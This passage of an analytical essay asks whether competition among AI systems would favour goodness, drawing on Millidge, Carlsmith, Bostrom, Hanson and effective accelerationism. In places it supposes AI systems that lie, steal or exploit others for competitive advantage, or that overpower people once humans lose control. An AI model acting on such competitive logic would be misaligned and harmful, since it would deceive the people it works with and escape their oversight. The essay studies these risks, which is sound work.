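The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a similar case about a future with trillions of competing AIs in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He argues that competition "naturally creates cooperation" because a group that works together can beat individuals who don't. On this account, affection helps us keep allies and anger helps us punish cheats. Rules such as "thou shalt not steal" summarize what usually works best for creatures that can't calculate the consequences of every theft. If human kindness arose this way, machines under similar pressure might evolve something like it.

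According to Millidge, competition can make agents morally better only if they have roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, good communication and a memory of how others have behaved. Their computing power must also be limited, since an agent that could work out exactly when cheating was safe would have no use for a general rule against it. AIs may meet some of these conditions better than people do. For example, they might read one another's internal states, which would make lying harder.

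Of the conditions reciprocity depends on, equal power is the most likely to fail between AIs and people. Suppose two parties each earn 3 units a round by trading, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. Continued trade is worth 300 units to each on average. If one party becomes strong enough to seize 400 units from the other without risk, reciprocity no longer protects the weaker party. One reader of Millidge's talk shared Hendrycks's worry that AIs might treat people as people have treated other animals.

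Cooperation can also serve bad ends. Companies that secretly agree to raise prices are cooperating well, and their customers pay for it.

Another reader objected that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. Cooperation among machines would show that they behave usefully toward each other, but not that they care about anyone or have experiences that matter morally. If they cooperated only because it benefited them, they would stop when it no longer did.

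So we can infer that what selection favors is good where cooperation helps everyone it affects, but not where it leaves someone out. Even biologists who emphasize cooperation don't always trust evolution to produce good outcomes. Corning (2025), in *Evolution and the Fate of Humankind*, gives cooperative effects an important role in evolution but also warns of a growing survival crisis that calls for a major change of course.

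### Would smarter systems become better ones?

Another argument is that if there are moral facts, more intelligent beings should be better at discovering them, just as they would be better at discovering the laws of physics. Assadi calls this realist moral convergence. He also describes a version that doesn't require moral facts, in which people might come to agree if they all reflected on their values carefully enough. The result could still depend on how they reflected and what values they started with.

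A current version of this argument concerns language models. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* describes how the AI safety researcher known as Davidad became much less worried about AI. Davidad now thinks that models are grasping a "natural abstraction of the Good", and that agents that already understand it would become even better by improving themselves.

Language models have learned a great deal about human morality because people have written so much about it, but knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it. A con artist may understand that his victims deserve better and use that understanding to win their trust. Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, so on his view a machine could know every moral truth and be indifferent to all of them. Some philosophers disagree and think that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to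 avoid it. Even if they are right, the motive might be too weak to outweigh the machine's other goals.

If moral knowledge did change how AI systems behaved, competition could still work against it. In the Price equation, moral learning between one version and the next belongs in the transmission term. Selection is a separate term, and it could remove the systems that had learned the most. In *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives several reasons why this might happen. For example, good agents may refuse to lie, steal or exploit others, and agents that don't stop to reflect may act sooner.

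Small handicaps add up. If two AI companies start out equal, and the honest one grows by 10% a year and the dishonest one by 11%, the dishonest one will be 1.6 times as large after 50 years and about 90 times as large after 500. But honesty may also bring in business, in which case the honest company could grow faster. The discovery argument works only if there is some such advantage, or if moral learning is fast enough to offset the losses from selection.

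### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists want technology and markets to advance as fast as possible, and they think nature tends in the same direction. One of the movement's founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), starts from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about the origin of life, in which "matter reconfigures itself such as to extract energy and utility from its environment". Another, quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, describes the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands" and adds that technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". In *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a discussion with founders of the movement, a speaker calls the progress driven by competition and capitalism "a net emergent good".

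The physics doesn't establish that intelligence will grow. The second law of thermodynamics says that the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease, which is compatible with a universe of dead stars. The sun releases far more energy than all life on Earth, without any intelligence. Biological evolution doesn't favor intelligence everywhere, as the continued success of bacteria shows.

The next step in the argument goes from what the universe does to what is good, a move Huxley would have recognized. A data center turns the same electricity into the same heat whether its computers are designing vaccines or writing spam, so we can't use the flow of energy to judge which use is better. Nor is something good just because we can't prevent it, as with the sun eventually burning out, so it doesn't help to reply, as some accelerationists do, that fighting the universe is pointless. And if nobody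 could stop technocapitalism, a movement to speed it up would be unnecessary.

Accelerationists have a better argument, which doesn't depend on physics. Economic growth has helped make billions of people healthier and richer, so more growth may do more good. The argument fills Hume's gap with the premise, which most people accept, that health and freedom from poverty are good. The dispute is then whether growth will keep helping people. Until now, companies have needed human workers and customers. Carlsmith expects advanced AI to do almost all work better and more cheaply than people. If that happens, past growth is a poor guide to how people would fare.

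### What competition might remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition could eliminate most of what makes life worth living, even in a very productive economy. He imagined digital minds that copy themselves and buy specialized skills from one another. A mind that handed over enough of its functions to efficient modules might stop being conscious. The economy would then continue to grow without any conscious beings to benefit from it.

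In another of Bostrom's scenarios, minds stay conscious but lose everything they enjoy. People may value humor, music and dancing partly because these once helped them show off their health and intelligence. Digital minds could prove their abilities with less effort, perhaps with a certified test, and would then gain no competitive advantage from having fun. If minds that only work left 2 copies each per generation, and an initially equal number of minds that spend some of their time on music left 1.9, the workers would outnumber the music lovers by 13 to 1 after 50 generations.

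The calculation assumes that music doesn't help a mind work. If music helped minds to rest or come up with ideas, some of it would survive, just as a demanding employer still has to give workers enough time off to keep them productive. Consciousness may be harder to remove than music. Carlsmith suggests that any intelligent mind that can model itself might be conscious, but he considers the question open. We don't know enough about consciousness to say which of its functions an unconscious program could perform with fewer resources.

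Bostrom's answer was a singleton, his term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government. Much as Huxley's gardener protects plants from competition, a singleton could tax or restrict the minds that had given up everything but work, so that the others could compete.

### Colonization races

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what unguided competition might do to civilizations that spread through space. He considers colonists who send out "seeds" to settle other stars. Whoever reaches an empty star first gets it, and colonists differ in how they travel and what they value.

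Competition at the frontier uses up every surplus. Suppose a colony launches 100 seeds and one in 50 survives the journey, founding two new colonies. A rival could send its seeds faster and have only one in 100 survive, founding one colony instead of two but getting there sooner. Any lineage that can make this trade will pull ahead, so in the long run each frontier colony leaves just one successor. Colonists who spend resources on anything other than speed fall behind. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling to ash and leaves the tree trunks mostly untouched.

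Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that these colonists could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives, as people living near subsistence have done. He neither praises nor condemns this future, and gives his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He adds that a few colonists might stay behind and resettle the burned regions. Selection at the frontier would hardly affect what they valued, so most of the settled volume could be much better or worse than the frontier.

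The race may also be less intense than Hanson supposes. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that his colonists make short trips and so go through many generations. Colonists who crossed huge distances in a single trip would go through few generations, giving selection less opportunity to act.

Carlsmith separates two problems in such races. In the first, everyone would prefer to burn fewer resources, so they can all gain by agreeing to slow down. Rival factory builders who both want to keep some stars might be in this position. The second involves what he calls "locusts", agents that value expansion for its own sake and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. No such agreement is possible with them. An agent with better values can copy most of a rival's methods, but if it burned galaxies for speed, it would destroy what it wanted to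 use.

Hanson defends competitive futures more directly in later writing. *On Evolved Values* (Hanson 2021) predicts that our descendants, biological or artificial, will eventually know that they simply value having more descendants. He expects this to disturb the few other people who care about the distant future. He sees stopping evolution as the only way to prevent it, but doesn't think that is worth doing, because it would require a civilization-wide government and might let civilization rot.

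In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson adds that future AIs will be our descendants, and that fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". Hume's gap applies here too, because fighting them may be a mistake for anyone who aims to leave descendants, but we can have other aims. *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs a moral argument that Hanson also makes. Future humans may also come to have values very unlike ours, so if we fear AIs more, we may just be favoring our own group. That charge would be fair if AIs and future humans were equally likely to kill people or create a worthless future, but Hanson's critics dispute that they are.

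### A future almost nobody would have chosen

The way of life of Hanson's colonists can prevail without anyone choosing it. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A future can fit this definition whether it is good or bad.

Farming is his main historical example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were less well fed and had more diseases, and most people would probably not have chosen their way of life. Yet farming eventually supported the societies that developed vaccines and widespread literacy. A competitive process can make life worse for thousands of years and still lead to something better, though this isn't guaranteed.

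Assadi doubts that competitive success and goodness are perfectly correlated. If the best possible future is many times better than a merely good one, even a small mismatch between the two could mean losing most of the possible value. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, calls such a loss "value erosion".

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future:

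- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, protected their fishery by limiting licenses and rotating the fishing spots, and they enforced the rules themselves.
- A strong defensive advantage could let groups ignore their competitors. Before ocean navigation improved, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans could live as they liked because farmers couldn't reach them.

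If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, we can set a lower limit on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no government) × P(no coordination | no government) × P(no defensive advantage | neither)

Someone who puts these at 60%, 60% and 50% should think an evolutionary future is at least 18% likely if humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AI first. The probability could be higher, because the three conditions only make it possible to choose. A world government, for example, might choose badly or collapse.

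AI could make the conditions easier to meet. Assadi suggests that AI systems might help countries negotiate, or preserve a civilization's goals indefinitely because they don't have to age or die. But he warns that a totalitarian world government might also last indefinitely, since it would have no rivals to fall behind. Preventing competition could then cause a greater loss than allowing it.

### Obedience and goodness

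Most AI systems now do roughly what people ask, but this doesn't mean they are becoming morally better. An obedient system helps a doctor treat patients, but it also helps a fraudster empty their bank accounts, which a good system would refuse to do. If 990 of every 1,000 users have harmless requests, both systems will please those 990, but the obedient one will also please the other 10, so user ratings would favor obedience.

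Selecting AI systems for docility can make people safer without making the systems good, because what an obedient system does depends on who gives the orders. A system that acted on its own moral views could be worse than an obedient one if those views were mistaken, so there is a case for preferring obedience while we can't tell whether a system's views are sound. That case supports keeping people in control, but it is no reason to expect AI systems to be good once people lose control.

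Competition can also help users when no single AI shares their aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several AIs with different aims. For example, two medical advisers might be built by different drug companies. Each would like to sell its own company's drug, and each has a reason to point out the weaknesses of the other's. If the user's aims are close to some weighted mixture of the AIs' aims, competition between the AIs can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned AI would. But this works because the user compares the AIs' advice and makes the decision, and it serves the user's aims whether they are good or bad.

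### What would a driven trend toward value look like?

To find out whether competition favors value, researchers would first need a measure of value that doesn't depend on popularity. Otherwise, the systems that spread would count as better by definition. Researchers could assess a system's conduct by testing whether it is honest when lying would be advantageous and it has no sign that anyone is checking. To assess the future a system helps bring about, they would have to estimate the system's effects on everyone's welfare. People disagree about how much animals count, and whether digital minds count at all, so a trend in value would be more convincing if it held under several moral views.

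Unlike body size, moral value has no obvious lower bound. AI systems can do good or harm, and more capable systems can do more of either. Unbiased change could therefore make the best systems better and the worst ones worse while the average stayed the same. Customers may refuse systems whose harm they can see, which would set a lower bound on visible behavior. Average visible behavior could then improve through a passive trend, because systems could spread upward but not below the bound. The bound wouldn't limit harm that customers can't see or don't mind.

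A driven trend would require successors to be morally better than their predecessors in most lineages. To test for one, researchers would have to examine models that criminals, armies and hobbyists have modified, as well as the flagship models of a few companies. They would also have to separate selection from transmission. If models improve only because developers train them to behave well, the trend is guided. Human history can't settle the question because it offers few independent cases. Carlsmith makes this point about liberal democracy, whose success over about a century is a small sample of the possible competition between political systems.

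The cause would also have to persist when conditions change. If cooperation spreads only because partners meet repeatedly, it should decline when they don't. In the earlier simulation of users choosing instructions for AI assistants, collective instructions were much rarer in large groups than in small ones. If a cause disappears as groups grow, it can't support a prediction about millions of agents.

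A stricter experiment would let populations of agents trade for many generations alongside a weak party that can neither reward nor punish them. Other traders would see how each agent had treated the weak party in some populations, but nobody would in the rest. Researchers would also run populations in which survival was random, to measure how much of any change came from copying alone. If kinder agents spread only where others could see how they behaved, selection would be favoring a good reputation. If they also spread where nobody could see, and kept spreading when the researchers changed the game, that would be the first real evidence that unguided competition favors goodness.
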